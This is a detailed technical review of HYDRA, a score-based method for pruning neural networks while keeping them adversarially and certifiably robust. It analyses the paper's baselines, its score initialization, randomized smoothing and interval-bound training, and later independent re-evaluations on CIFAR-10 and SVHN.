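| Network | Dense | Magnitude pruning, 99% | HYDRA, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 63% | 54% | 57% |
| WRN-28-4 | 67% | 54% | 63% |

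If HYDRA's VGG-16 had kept only 54% of its correct answers under attack, as the magnitude-pruned network did, its robust accuracy would have been 39.5% instead of 41.7%. About 5.4 points of its 7.6-point gain come from classifying more clean images correctly, and 2.2 from resisting the attack better. On WRN-28-4, 4.9 of the 11.2 points come from clean accuracy and 6.3 from resistance. On ImageNet, almost all of the gain comes from clean accuracy. The reviewer's suspicion is largely right for two of the three networks and only partly right for WRN-28-4.

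As a control, Sehwag and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 by 99% using ordinary training, with no attacks in any step. HYDRA reached 90.4% clean accuracy and magnitude pruning 86.1%, so trained scores beat weight size even without adversarial training. The gain of 4.3 points is smaller than HYDRA's gains with adversarial training, which were 10.0 points of clean accuracy and 7.6 points of robust accuracy. But an ordinary network makes far fewer errors to begin with. HYDRA removes 31% of the magnitude-pruned network's errors in ordinary training and 12% of its errors under attack in adversarial training.

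This control changes the loss in pretraining, score training and fine-tuning at once, so it cannot show how much of the result depends on using a robust loss in score training, the idea that sets HYDRA apart from earlier work. After reading the team's reply, the same reviewer raised this point again and asked them to separate the effect of the pruning algorithm from that of the loss.

A direct test would start from one adversarially trained network and train its scores twice, once on clean images and once on attacked ones. Fine-tuning both pruned networks adversarially would then show what the robust loss contributes. One reason to expect some difference is that the two losses can lead to different scores for the same weight, as in the example of the weight of 0.3. Another is that adversarial training generally produces different networks from ordinary training. But the pretrained weights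 already carry information about robustness. Fine-tuning adds more and could hide much of the difference between the two masks at moderate pruning ratios.

### The choice of baselines

Other objections concerned the methods HYDRA was compared with. One reviewer called magnitude pruning with adversarial training a weak baseline and argued that the main comparison should be with ADMM-based pruning, which also uses a robust loss while selecting which weights to shrink. Another disputed the team's description of magnitude pruning as a long-standing gold standard and pointed to stronger methods for ordinary networks. The meta-review, summarizing the reviews, recommended the paper for its simple idea and thorough experiments but said it should use the strongest possible baseline throughout.

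The paper also compares HYDRA with ADMM-based pruning on VGG-16. At a pruning ratio of 99%, HYDRA reached 59.9% clean and 37.9% robust accuracy, and ADMM reached 55.2% and 34.1%. Both methods' accuracies are lower than those in the main comparison, so they come from a different training set-up. HYDRA's lead of 3.8 points in robust accuracy is about half its lead over magnitude pruning.

After the reviewers asked for more comparisons, the team tested the two methods on six other networks at the same pruning ratio. HYDRA did better on all six, and on five of them it led by 2.9 to 6.3 points in robust accuracy. ResNet-18, for example, reached 69.0% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy with HYDRA, against 58.7% and 36.1% with ADMM. The sixth was MobileNet-v2, which is designed to be small even before pruning. ADMM training failed on it, leaving accuracy at 10%, the level of random guessing, while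 HYDRA reached 39.7% clean and 26.4% robust accuracy.

They also tried methods that prune at other times. SNIP chooses the mask before training. With adversarial training at a 99% pruning ratio, it reached 27.2% robust accuracy, little better than the 24.6% of a sparse network trained from scratch. STR learns a pruning threshold for each layer during training. With adversarial training, it reached 33.2% on ResNet-18, well below HYDRA's 41.6%. The ranking of pruning methods on ordinary networks therefore does not necessarily hold for robust ones, though these methods may have needed more tuning for adversarial training than a short reply to reviewers allowed.

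The team also tested sparse networks that others had trained with STR and with RigL, a method that removes and regrows weights during training. Networks from both methods had at most 0.5% accuracy under attack, which the team presented as evidence that the pruning step must take robustness into account. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks were trained without adversarial examples, and a dense network trained the same way would also fail.

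### An independent comparison

Piras and colleagues later retrained HYDRA, ADMM-based pruning and magnitude pruning and tested them all with AutoAttack, which removes the doubts about the extra data and the weaker attack. Their survey also notes that few papers on robust pruning compare a complicated method with magnitude pruning, so HYDRA did more than most by including that baseline, whether or not it was weak. The table gives the robust accuracies they measured on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

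| Network | Pruning ratio | Magnitude pruning | ADMM | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90% | 35.5 | 39.9 | 43.8 |
| | 95% | 32.5 | 38.4 | 42.6 |
| | 99% | 27.5 | 31.3 | 35.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 39.7 | 43.7 | 43.3 |
| | 95% | 37.6 | 42.6 | 42.5 |
| | 99% | 30.0 | 37.2 | 38.8 |

HYDRA beats magnitude pruning in every comparison, by 8 to 10 points on VGG-16 and by 4 to 9 on ResNet-18. At 90% sparsity on VGG-16 the gap is 8.3 points, much larger than the 1.8 points that Sehwag and colleagues reported. Their baseline started from the same dense network as HYDRA, but the survey does not list the dense networks behind its magnitude-pruning results, so some of the larger gap may come from training rather than from the mask. Part of the gap also comes from giving every layer the same budget, since magnitude pruning improved when Piras and colleagues let the budgets differ.

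HYDRA's lead over ADMM is less secure. HYDRA is clearly ahead on VGG-16, the network in the original comparison, but on ResNet-18 the two are level at 90% and 95% pruning, and HYDRA leads by only 1.6 points at 99%. That 99% gap was 5.5 points in the six extra comparisons. ADMM's ResNet-18 also had higher clean accuracy at 90% pruning, 80.5% against HYDRA's 76.7%.

HYDRA and ADMM also start from dense networks with different robust accuracy, because they use different versions of adversarial training. Before pruning, HYDRA's ResNet-18 had 46.9% robust accuracy and ADMM's had 44.4%. HYDRA lost 3.6 points at a pruning ratio of 90% and 8.1 at 99%, while ADMM lost 0.7 and 7.2. HYDRA's small lead at 99% on this network therefore comes from its better dense network. On VGG-16 the dense networks are closer, at 42.8% for HYDRA and 41.6% for ADMM, and at 99% HYDRA loses 7.2 points while ADMM loses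 10.3.

HYDRA's VGG-16 with 90% of its weights pruned scored one percentage point higher under AutoAttack than the dense network. Adversarially trained networks often overfit their training images, and pruning can reduce this, but a one-point difference could also be chance. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The dense VGG-16 had 45.7% robust accuracy there, and HYDRA's pruned versions had 45.9% at a 90% pruning ratio and 40.3% at 99%.

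The ranking of methods also depends partly on the perturbation budget, so testing at a single budget can hide differences between them. Piras and colleagues measured how robust accuracy fell as the budget grew, for HYDRA and the two methods that did best overall at 8/255. The other two were ahead at small budgets and around 8/255, but at larger budgets HYDRA's networks were the most robust at every pruning ratio.

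## The starting values of the scores, 2020

HYDRA searches for its mask for only 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, so the result depends heavily on the starting scores. Edge-popup starts its scores at random, but Sehwag and colleagues found that random starts brought little or no gain in an adversarially trained network. They credit much of HYDRA's accuracy to scaled initialization, which computes each starting score from the pretrained weight. Two reviewers asked why this works so much better. Sehwag and colleagues briefly explain it in terms of gradient size, but a fuller explanation follows from how the scores update.

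### The formula

For a weight $\theta_i$ in a layer whose units each have $n$ inputs, the starting score is

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\max_j|\theta_j|}$$

Here $n$ is the fan-in, which in a convolutional layer equals the number of positions in a filter times the number of input channels. A 3×3 filter over three colour channels has a fan-in of 27. Dividing by the largest absolute weight in the layer puts every value between −1 and 1. The square root then shrinks the values, more so in layers with more inputs.

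For the same four weights, 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, in a layer with a fan-in of 150, the factor is 0.2 and the starting scores are 0.200, −0.111, 0.067 and −0.022. The absolute values of the scores rank in the same order as those of the weights, so the search starts from the magnitude-pruned network. One reviewer accurately described the rule as biasing importance towards magnitudes.

The 6 comes from Kaiming initialization, a standard recipe that gives a new network random starting weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. Numbers drawn uniformly between $-a$ and $a$ have a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{3}$, so the uniform version of the recipe has $a = \sqrt{6/n}$. The largest score in each HYDRA layer is therefore the largest this version could produce. Scaled initialization covers the same range as random initialization, but it gives the high scores to the large weights.

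### Scaled against random starts

Sehwag and colleagues compared scaled initialization on VGG-16 with four random starts, the normal and uniform versions of Kaiming initialization and of a similar method, Xavier. The table gives clean and then robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, in per cent, and shows the four random starts as a range. The last row is a sparse network trained adversarially from scratch.

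| Method | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled start | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Random starts | 74.8–75.3 / 44.8–45.2 | 72.4–73.3 / 42.1–42.5 | 65.4–66.3 / 36.4–36.8 |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| Sparse from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

The four random starts never differ by more than 0.4 points of robust accuracy, and the scaled start beats all of them by 4 to 7 points at every pruning ratio. At 90% pruning, this lead is more than twice HYDRA's 1.8-point lead over magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest weights. Training scores from a random start therefore does worse at that ratio than magnitude pruning.

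At 99%, however, the random starts beat magnitude pruning by about 2.5 points of robust accuracy, a third of the gain that HYDRA makes from the scaled start. The paper's claim that score training brings negligible gains without scaled initialization therefore holds at 90% and 95% but is too strong at 99%.

The paper also says that random starts perform even worse than training from scratch, but its figures do not support this. At 90% pruning, the random starts are less than a point behind in robust accuracy and slightly ahead in clean accuracy. At 95% the two are level in robust accuracy, and at 99% the random starts lead by 12 points in robust accuracy and more than 30 in clean accuracy. These figures come from one network on one dataset, without repeated runs.

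### Why a random start searches poorly

A magnitude mask and a random mask both leave a network that barely works, so the scaled start must be better because the network can improve more from there.

Sehwag and colleagues tracked the search epoch by epoch at a 99% pruning ratio. With the scaled starting values, the search converged faster and found a better network, and the gradients were larger throughout. The researchers attribute the better result to the larger gradients.

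A rough calculation shows why a random mask should make gradients small. The gradient for a score is $g_i\theta_i$, where $g_i$ is the product of the signal arriving at the weight and the sensitivity of the loss to the unit the weight feeds. A random mask that keeps 1% of a layer's weights keeps about 1% of the sum of their squares, so the signal leaving the layer typically shrinks to about a tenth of its size. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a mask that keeps the largest 1% by magnitude keeps about 8.5% of that sum, and the signal shrinks only to about 29%. This shrinkage compounds from layer to layer, for both the forward signal and the backward gradient. Layers that rescale the signal, common in networks such as VGG-16, offset some of it.

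Small layers have a different problem. The last layer of VGG-16 connects 256 units to ten classes, and at 99% pruning it keeps about 25 of its 2,560 weights. If these are chosen at random, there is roughly an even chance that at least one class has no weights left, and the output for such a class does not depend on the image.

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in ordinary training, where sparse networks with random starting weights have poor gradient flow and most generalize much worse than dense ones. They trained weights, not scores, so their result supports the explanation but does not test it.

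Random starting scores also put useless weights into the mask and make them hard to remove. Most weights in a trained layer are close to zero, so most of those with a high random score are too. Because the update to a score is proportional to its weight, the score of a near-zero weight hardly changes, however useless the weight is. Such a weight leaves the mask only when the scores of other weights rise above its own, and the score of a large weight that started low may have to rise through most of the range to do so.

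Edge-popup avoids much of this problem because its conditions are easier. Ramanujan and colleagues kept far more of the weights and trained the scores for 100 epochs. Their weights were random, so the magnitudes held no information from earlier training that random initial scores would discard.

If small gradients were the only problem, a higher learning rate would help the scores that start at random values, but the published comparison doesn't include a run that tests this. The team generally started the pruning step at a learning rate of 0.1, decayed it towards zero along a cosine curve, and avoided tuning it separately for each network.

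### The factor as a learning rate

The factor $\sqrt{6/n}$ does not change the first mask, but it affects how soon later masks differ from it. This effect follows from the update rule, though Sehwag and colleagues motivate the factor only by reference to Kaiming initialization.

The straight-through gradient depends on the weights and the current mask, but not on the size of the scores. If every score in a layer starts out five times smaller, the first mask and the gradients are unchanged, so the first update is the same size as before but five times larger relative to the scores. The mask then evolves exactly as it would have with the original scores and a learning rate five times higher.

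In the layer with four weights, $g\theta$ was −0.45 for the pruned weight 0.3 and 0.10 for the kept weight −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between their absolute scores shrinks by 0.055 per step. Without the factor of 0.2, the gap starts at 0.222, and the two weights swap places in the mask on the fifth step if the gradients stay the same. With the factor, the gap starts at 0.044, and they swap on the first step.

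Researchers working on binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or +1, reached the same conclusion earlier. These networks train a hidden real number for each weight and use only its sign, much as HYDRA uses only the ranking of its scores. In *Latent Weights Do Not Exist*, Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) proved that multiplying the learning rate and the starting values by the same constant changes nothing, provided the gradient does not depend on the size of the hidden numbers. They describe that size as inertia, since a larger number needs a stronger or longer push before the weight flips. In their experiments a learning rate of 1 worked much better than 0.01, and they got the same improvement at 0.01 by multiplying the starting values by 0.01.

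In *Understanding weight-magnitude hyperparameters in training binary networks*, Quist, Li and van Gemert (2023) counted how often weights flipped during training on CIFAR-10. Raising the learning rate had the same effect on the count as shrinking the starting values by the same factor. When the learning rate was too low for the starting values, the weights flipped too rarely.

HYDRA ranks each layer separately, so its factor has the same effect as setting a separate learning rate for each layer. In the largest layers of VGG-16, which have 3×3 filters and 512 input channels, the fan-in is 4,608 and the factor is about 0.036. The scores in these layers reorder as if they had started without the factor and with a learning rate 28 times higher. In the first layer, the fan-in is 27 and the factor is 0.47, which is equivalent to a learning rate only about twice as high.

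This difference between layers makes sense because the score gradients are scaled by the weights. Layers with many inputs tend to have small weights and therefore small score updates, but without the factor their scores would start as large as those of any other layer. Mallya and colleagues had noticed the same imbalance in Piggyback. The factor offsets the imbalance as long as the largest trained weight in a layer still shrinks roughly in line with $\sqrt{1/n}$. One unusually large weight can disturb this by lowering all the other starting scores in its layer, which speeds up the swaps there.

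The argument still holds with momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running sum of past gradients, because this sum does not depend on the size of the scores either. Weight decay breaks the exact equivalence because it shrinks every score at each step by a small percentage that grows with the learning rate. To restore it, the decay setting has to be reduced by the same factor that the learning rate is increased, as Quist and colleagues did in their experiments. Decay alone never reorders the scores, since it shrinks them all in proportion, but it makes the starting scores fade, so recent gradients count for more late in a long search.

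### How much the exact factor matters

Sehwag and colleagues tested the factor by replacing the 6 with other values $k$ and by leaving the factor out. They pruned 99% of VGG-16's weights and measured accuracy in per cent after score training and before fine-tuning.

| $k$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No factor | 57.9 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 62.4 | 33.9 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 35.7 |
| 6 | 66.8 | 35.8 |
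| 8 | 66.7 | 34.7 |
| 10 | 66.4 | 35.7 |
| 12 | 65.0 | 33.2 |
| 14 | 66.1 | 35.2 |

Every version with a factor beats the version without one, by 1.6 to 4.2 points of robust accuracy. The evidence for $k=6$ in particular is weak, since it leads 4 and 10 by only 0.1 points in robust accuracy and 8 by only 0.1 points in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also fluctuates between neighbouring values, from 35.7 at $k=10$ to 33.2 at 12 and back to 35.2 at 14. Much of this variation is likely to be noise, since a real optimum would probably give a smoother curve.

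Interpreting the factor as a learning rate explains why such a broad range of $k$ works. Going from $k=2$ to $k=14$ makes the starting scores only 2.6 times larger, because they scale with its square root. Leaving out the factor makes them 28 times larger in the largest layers, and even then the result is only about four points worse. Fine-tuning may narrow the gap, but the test stopped before that step.

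Even without a factor, the search reaches 31.6% from a starting mask that probably performs no better than guessing. With $k=6$, the network has 66.8% clean and 35.8% robust accuracy before any fine-tuning. Both are higher than the 63.2% and 34.1% that the magnitude-pruned network had after 100 epochs of fine-tuning.

### Staying near the magnitude solution

Starting from the magnitude mask has a cost, because the search may never get far from it. The update rule shows how strong the pull is. Let $c$ be the factor, $M$ the largest absolute weight in the layer, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $g_i^{(r)}$ the gradient at step $r$. Without momentum or weight decay, and as long as a score does not change sign, its absolute value after $t$ steps is

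$$|s_i^{(t)}| = |\theta_i|\left(\frac{c}{M} - \alpha\sum_{r=0}^{t-1} g_i^{(r)}\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the same for the whole layer. The second term adds up, over all the batches so far, how strongly gradient descent would have pushed the weight away from zero. If $c$ is very large, the first term dominates and the result is magnitude pruning. As $c$ gets smaller, the gradients count for more.

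The size of the weight multiplies both terms, so it still affects the ranking however small $c$ is. For a weight of 0.01 to outrank one of 0.1, its bracket must be more than ten times as large. Sehwag and colleagues noticed that HYDRA keeps many fairly small weights but prunes the very smallest, and they concluded from the search that these are unnecessary. But the smallest weights start at the bottom of the ranking and receive the smallest updates, so they would mostly stay there even if some were useful.

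With the same dense network, the search ended 4 to 7 points lower when it began at a random mask, so 20 epochs are not enough to remove the effect of the starting point. The search could therefore miss better masks that lie far from the magnitude solution. The diminishing gains from longer score training are also consistent with the search settling near its starting point.

The learning rate also affects how far the search moves from the magnitude mask. For some networks, mostly those trained for certified robustness, Sehwag and colleagues found a learning rate of 0.1 too high and used 0.001 in the pruning step. Apart from weight decay, this affects the ranking in the same way as making the starting scores a hundred times larger, so these searches probably stayed much closer to the magnitude mask.

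*Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024), which presents the method HARP, also describes score initialization as key to better weight pruning, and it varies the starting values of HARP's layer budgets too. In 2025, Piras and colleagues studied how much the mask changes during the search, in experiments where both HARP and HYDRA still choose masks by scores of this kind.

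## Masks trained for certified robustness, from 2020

HYDRA's score search needs only a loss whose gradient reaches the masked weights, so Sehwag and colleagues could replace the adversarial loss with one designed for certified robustness and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The search minimizes the average of this certified loss, $L_{\text{cert}}$, over the training images, and pretraining and fine-tuning use the same loss. The product $g_i\theta_i$, which drives the score updates, estimates how much the certified loss would change if weight $i$ were added to the network.

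The team tried three losses for certified robustness. Randomized smoothing trains the network on noisy images and certifies it afterwards by sampling. CROWN-IBP and MixTrain train it to minimize a calculated upper bound on the worst-case loss. All three targeted perturbations of up to 2/255 in the maximum norm.

### How smoothing certifies an image

A smoothed classifier runs a network on noisy copies of an image $x$ and returns the most common prediction, called the top class. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each value in the image. Let $p$ be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the top class.

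Suppose an attacker changes the image by $\delta$. The noisy copies then come from the same bell-shaped distribution, shifted by the Euclidean length of $\delta$. A shift of a given length can change the probability of any outcome only so much, and the worst case has an exact formula:

$$p(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The top class keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is above one half, which means that the expression in brackets is positive. This gives the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues:

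$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This formula depends on the network only through how often it returns the top class. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property of smoothing. The same proof therefore applies to pruned and dense networks.

Computing $p$ exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Sehwag and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class, then counted how many of 10,000 fresh copies the network assigned to that class. They used this count to calculate a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and put the bound into the formula.

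### HYDRA's certificate in numbers

Sehwag and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.25$ and required a radius of 110/255, or about 0.431. The top class therefore needs a probability $p$ of about 0.958, since $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ must be $0.431/0.25 = 1.725$.

An image needs roughly 9,640 of 10,000 votes to show with 99.9% confidence that the network's true probability is at least 0.958. A network with a true probability just below 0.958 would reach 9,580 votes about half the time. The count varies from one sample to the next with a standard deviation of about 20, so the required count is about three standard deviations above 9,580.

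The certificate limits the Euclidean length of a change, but the budget is in the maximum norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each changes by at most $r$, the Euclidean length is at most $r\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55.4r$. The certified radius is 110/255, so $r$ can be at most 110/55.4 = 1.985 levels out of 255, just under the stated budget of 2/255. An attacker could change up to 3,025 of the 3,072 values by two full levels and stay within the certified radius, but changing all of them would slightly exceed it. The difference hardly affects the results.

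The same certificate also covers much larger changes outside the maximum-norm budget, such as changing one value by 110 levels. Some networks that withstand every change of 2/255 will therefore not get the certificate.

These settings cannot certify robustness to the budget of 8/255 common in adversarial training, because covering it takes a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Even if the model classified all 10,000 copies the same way, the lower limit for $p$ would be 0.9993 and the radius only 0.80. More noise would increase the radius but also make the images harder to classify.

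The simple formula groups all the other classes into one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that it gives no guarantee when the top class has half the votes or fewer, while a formula that also uses the runner-up's share still can. If the top class has a probability of 90% and the other nine share the rest equally, the simple formula gives a radius of 0.32, which falls short of HYDRA's threshold, and the two-class formula gives 0.45, which passes. These figures ignore sampling error, which would reduce both.

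### Training the scores on noise

The vote count itself is of little use as a loss, since a small change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged. Sehwag and colleagues instead used stability training, similar to that of Carmon and colleagues. It has the form of TRADES, with random noise in place of the attack:

$$L_{\text{cert}} = L(\theta\odot m,\,x,\,y) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

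$f(x)$ is the masked network's list of class probabilities for $x$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the noisy image are from those for the clean one, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards answers that stay the same under noise, which should make the votes more one-sided.

A step of this training doesn't search for a worst-case perturbation, so it takes much less compute than a step of adversarial training, which runs ten attack rounds. The loss does not include the certified radius, so a mask that lowers the loss should usually raise the number of certified images but is not guaranteed to.

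The table gives certified accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent, for magnitude pruning and then HYDRA.

| Dataset | Network | Dense | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 61.1 | 59.6 / 60.7 | 56.8 / 59.9 | 44.1 / 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-4 | 63.3 | 61.0 / 63.0 | 59.9 / 62.5 | 49.1 / 56.0 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 60.1 | 59.9 / 59.9 | 59.8 / 59.3 | 51.9 / 58.6 |
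| SVHN | WRN-28-4 | 62.2 | 62.2 / 62.3 | 61.4 / 62.0 | 45.0 / 59.6 |

As with adversarial training, HYDRA's average gain grows with the pruning ratio, from 0.8 points at 90% to about 1.5 at 95% and 9.6 at 99%. On SVHN, magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% is already so close to the dense network that a better mask can recover almost nothing.

The clean accuracies printed for the magnitude-pruned WRN-28-4 are almost certainly a copying error, which makes them unreliable to reuse. They are 82.3, 80.3 and 65.1 on CIFAR-10 and 92.4, 92.2 and 87.5 on SVHN, identical to the values for VGG-16 in all six rows. HYDRA's clean gains on WRN-28-4 are therefore unreliable, including the largest, 13.1 points, and so is the average clean gain of 3.9 points that the paper reports for smoothing. The average over the VGG-16 rows alone is 3.4 points. The certified accuracies of the two networks differ and show no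 sign of the same error.

On VGG-16, where the clean accuracy figures are usable, most of HYDRA's gain in certified accuracy at 99% pruning again accompanies a rise in clean accuracy. Certified accuracy is 68% of clean accuracy for the magnitude-pruned network and 71% for HYDRA's. At 68%, HYDRA's certified accuracy would have been 52.2% instead of 54.4%, so about 8 of the 10.3 points gained go with the higher clean accuracy. This split is rough because smoothing certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, while clean accuracy may refer to the network's answer for the original image.

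### Interval bounds, CROWN-IBP and MixTrain

The other two losses come from calculating how far the network's outputs can move. The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

$W$ is the weight matrix, $|W|$ contains the absolute values of its entries, and $b$ is a constant added to each unit. For example, a unit might have weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. If each input can move by up to 0.01, the output can move by up to 0.018. If pruning leaves only the weights 0.9 and −0.5, the output can move by up to 0.014.

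The interval then passes through the activation function, usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At the last layer, the calculation combines the lowest possible output for the correct class with the highest possible outputs for all the others. The loss on this combination is an upper bound on the loss under any attack within the budget. If the correct class still has the highest output, the image is certified without sampling and with no chance of error.

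IBP takes little computation, but its bounds are loose because it assumes that every unit can reach its worst value at the same time. CROWN bounds the outputs by linear functions of the input, which is tighter but takes far more computation. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and a single backward pass of linear bounds from the outputs. Sehwag and colleagues increased the training budget from zero to 2/255 over 60 epochs while gradually replacing the CROWN-IBP bound in the loss with the plain interval bound. After that, the loss used only the interval bound, which they also used to certify the finished networks.

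MixTrain, which two of HYDRA's four researchers helped develop, also relies on linear relaxations. It combines the ordinary loss with a certified loss, which it computes on only a few sampled images to save time. Sehwag and colleagues sampled five images for the smaller network and one for the larger.

Neither method worked on large networks or networks with batch normalization, which rescales signals in VGG-16. The team therefore used two small convolutional networks, CNN-small with 0.21 million weights and CNN-large with 2.46 million. At 99% pruning, CNN-small keeps about 2,100 weights. Its last layer, which connects 100 units to ten classes, keeps 10 of its 1,000 weights, an average of one per class.

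When scores are trained on interval bounds, a weight affects both the midpoint of a unit's output and its half-width, and a wider interval can never lower the loss. But a pruned weight has a masked value of zero, where the $|W|$ in the formula for $r'$ has no defined slope. Software such as PyTorch sets the slope there to zero. The score update for a pruned weight therefore reflects its effect on the midpoint but omits the width it would add, while the update for a kept weight reflects both. The update thus underestimates the loss that would result from restoring a pruned weight, which could be one reason why HYDRA gained so little with CROWN-IBP.

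| Loss | Dataset | Network | Dense | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10 | CNN-small | 42.0 | 42.4 / 42.9 | 40.3 / 40.0 | 17.3 / 29.5 |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10 | CNN-large | 45.5 | 46.9 / 47.0 | 46.1 / 46.2 | 34.6 / 39.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | SVHN | CNN-small | 40.8 | 40.3 / 40.6 | 34.8 / 36.7 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | SVHN | CNN-large | 47.1 | 48.5 / 48.9 | 47.2 / 47.6 | 38.2 / 42.8 |
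| MixTrain | CIFAR-10 | CNN-small | 46.8 | 35.3 / 41.0 | 24.0 / 38.3 | 10.0 / 24.9 |
| MixTrain | CIFAR-10 | CNN-large | 47.7 | 47.1 / 49.6 | 39.3 / 45.3 | 25.8 / 35.3 |
| MixTrain | SVHN | CNN-small | 48.4 | 41.6 / 45.7 | 19.6 / 33.7 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| MixTrain | SVHN | CNN-large | 56.9 | 57.0 / 57.9 | 19.6 / 53.7 | 19.6 / 19.6 |

These are certified accuracies in per cent, again with magnitude pruning first. Sehwag and colleagues report an average gain of 2.0 points for CROWN-IBP and 8.8 for MixTrain.

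### Gains that come from a collapsed baseline

The figure 19.6 appears eight times in the SVHN rows because 19.6% of the test images show the digit 1, the most common class. A network with this accuracy has collapsed to labeling every image a 1. On CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images per class, the same failure gives 10.0%. A collapsed network has identical clean and certified accuracy because no attack can change its answer.

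The largest improvement that Sehwag and colleagues report in these comparisons, 34.1 points, is the gap between a working network and a failed one. On SVHN with MixTrain, the magnitude-pruned CNN-large had 57.0% certified accuracy at a pruning ratio of 90%, as good as the dense network, but collapsed to 19.6% at 95%. HYDRA's network still had 53.7% at 95%, but it also collapsed at 99%. The score search was useful because it let the network reach a higher pruning ratio before training failed, but the 34.1-point gap shows little about how much better one working mask is than another.

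In three of the twelve MixTrain comparisons, the baseline collapsed but the HYDRA network did not, and these three account for about 60% of the total gain. In two others, both networks collapsed and the gain was zero. HYDRA's gain averages 6.1 points over the remaining seven, so its advantage with MixTrain does not come only from the baseline's collapses.

With CROWN-IBP, HYDRA's average gain over magnitude pruning is only 0.4 points at 90% and 95% pruning, and magnitude pruning is ahead in one of those eight comparisons. Half of the total gain comes from a single comparison, CNN-small on CIFAR-10 at 99%, where the magnitude-pruned network had fallen to 17.3%.

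Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, reran the SVHN experiment on CNN-large with CROWN-IBP, using HYDRA's published code. Magnitude pruning did better than HYDRA at all three pruning ratios, with 49.5% against 48.6% at 90%, 45.6% against 44.2% at 95% and 47.5% against 44.1% at 99%. Their magnitude-pruned network at 99% was nine points better than the one in the original paper, and also better than their own at 95%, which had five times as many weights. Such erratic results suggest that the outcome of a single run depends heavily on chance. Taken together, the original and rerun results give no good reason to prefer trained scores for CROWN-IBP.

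Magnitude may also be a better guide for pruning these networks than for pruning others. The half-width formula adds up absolute weights, so training on interval bounds pushes weights towards zero unless they help classification enough to outweigh the width they add. A weight that is still large after training is therefore one that helps enough. Sehwag and colleagues likewise suggested that both bound-based losses favour small weights, which might explain why HYDRA's masks for those losses pruned so few of the smallest weights.

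### Whether sparsity itself helps the proof

Pruning should make certification easier because, under the formula $r' = |W|r$, each deleted weight narrows the interval of the unit it feeds. Sehwag and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of CNN-large, trained with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, rose from 45.5% when dense to 46.1% with 90% of its weights removed. They described the gain as better generalization.

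This is weak evidence that sparsity itself helps. Certified accuracy was already 46.1% with 10% of the weights removed, and it stayed between 45.9% and 46.1% at every ratio up to 90%. If narrower intervals were responsible, the gain should grow as more weights are removed. The pruned networks were also fine-tuned, unlike the dense network, and extra training could produce the same gain at every ratio. The main results give 47.0% for the same network at 90%, a discrepancy larger than the gain itself. Magnitude pruning reached 46.9% there, so the gain does not come from trained scores. The paper's appendix describes improvement across all the CROWN-IBP experiments, but CNN-small on SVHN fell from 40.8% to 40.6%.

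Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly, with a verifier called Beta-CROWN that is much tighter than interval bounds. ReLUs make verification difficult for such verifiers. If the interval entering a ReLU is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is linear over that interval and easy to bound. If the interval includes zero, the unit is unstable, and the verifier has to use a loose approximation or examine the two cases separately. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstable units, so with many of them the verifier runs out of time. Narrower intervals should leave fewer units unstable, and Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable units generally fell as they pruned more.

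The effect is clearest in their networks trained adversarially with a one-step attack. The dense CIFAR-10 network classified 68.6% of images correctly under attack, but Beta-CROWN could certify only 1.5%, taking an average of 279 seconds per image against a limit of 300. After magnitude pruning removed 97% of the weights, accuracy under attack fell to 55.4%, but certified accuracy rose to 23.5% and verification took half as long.

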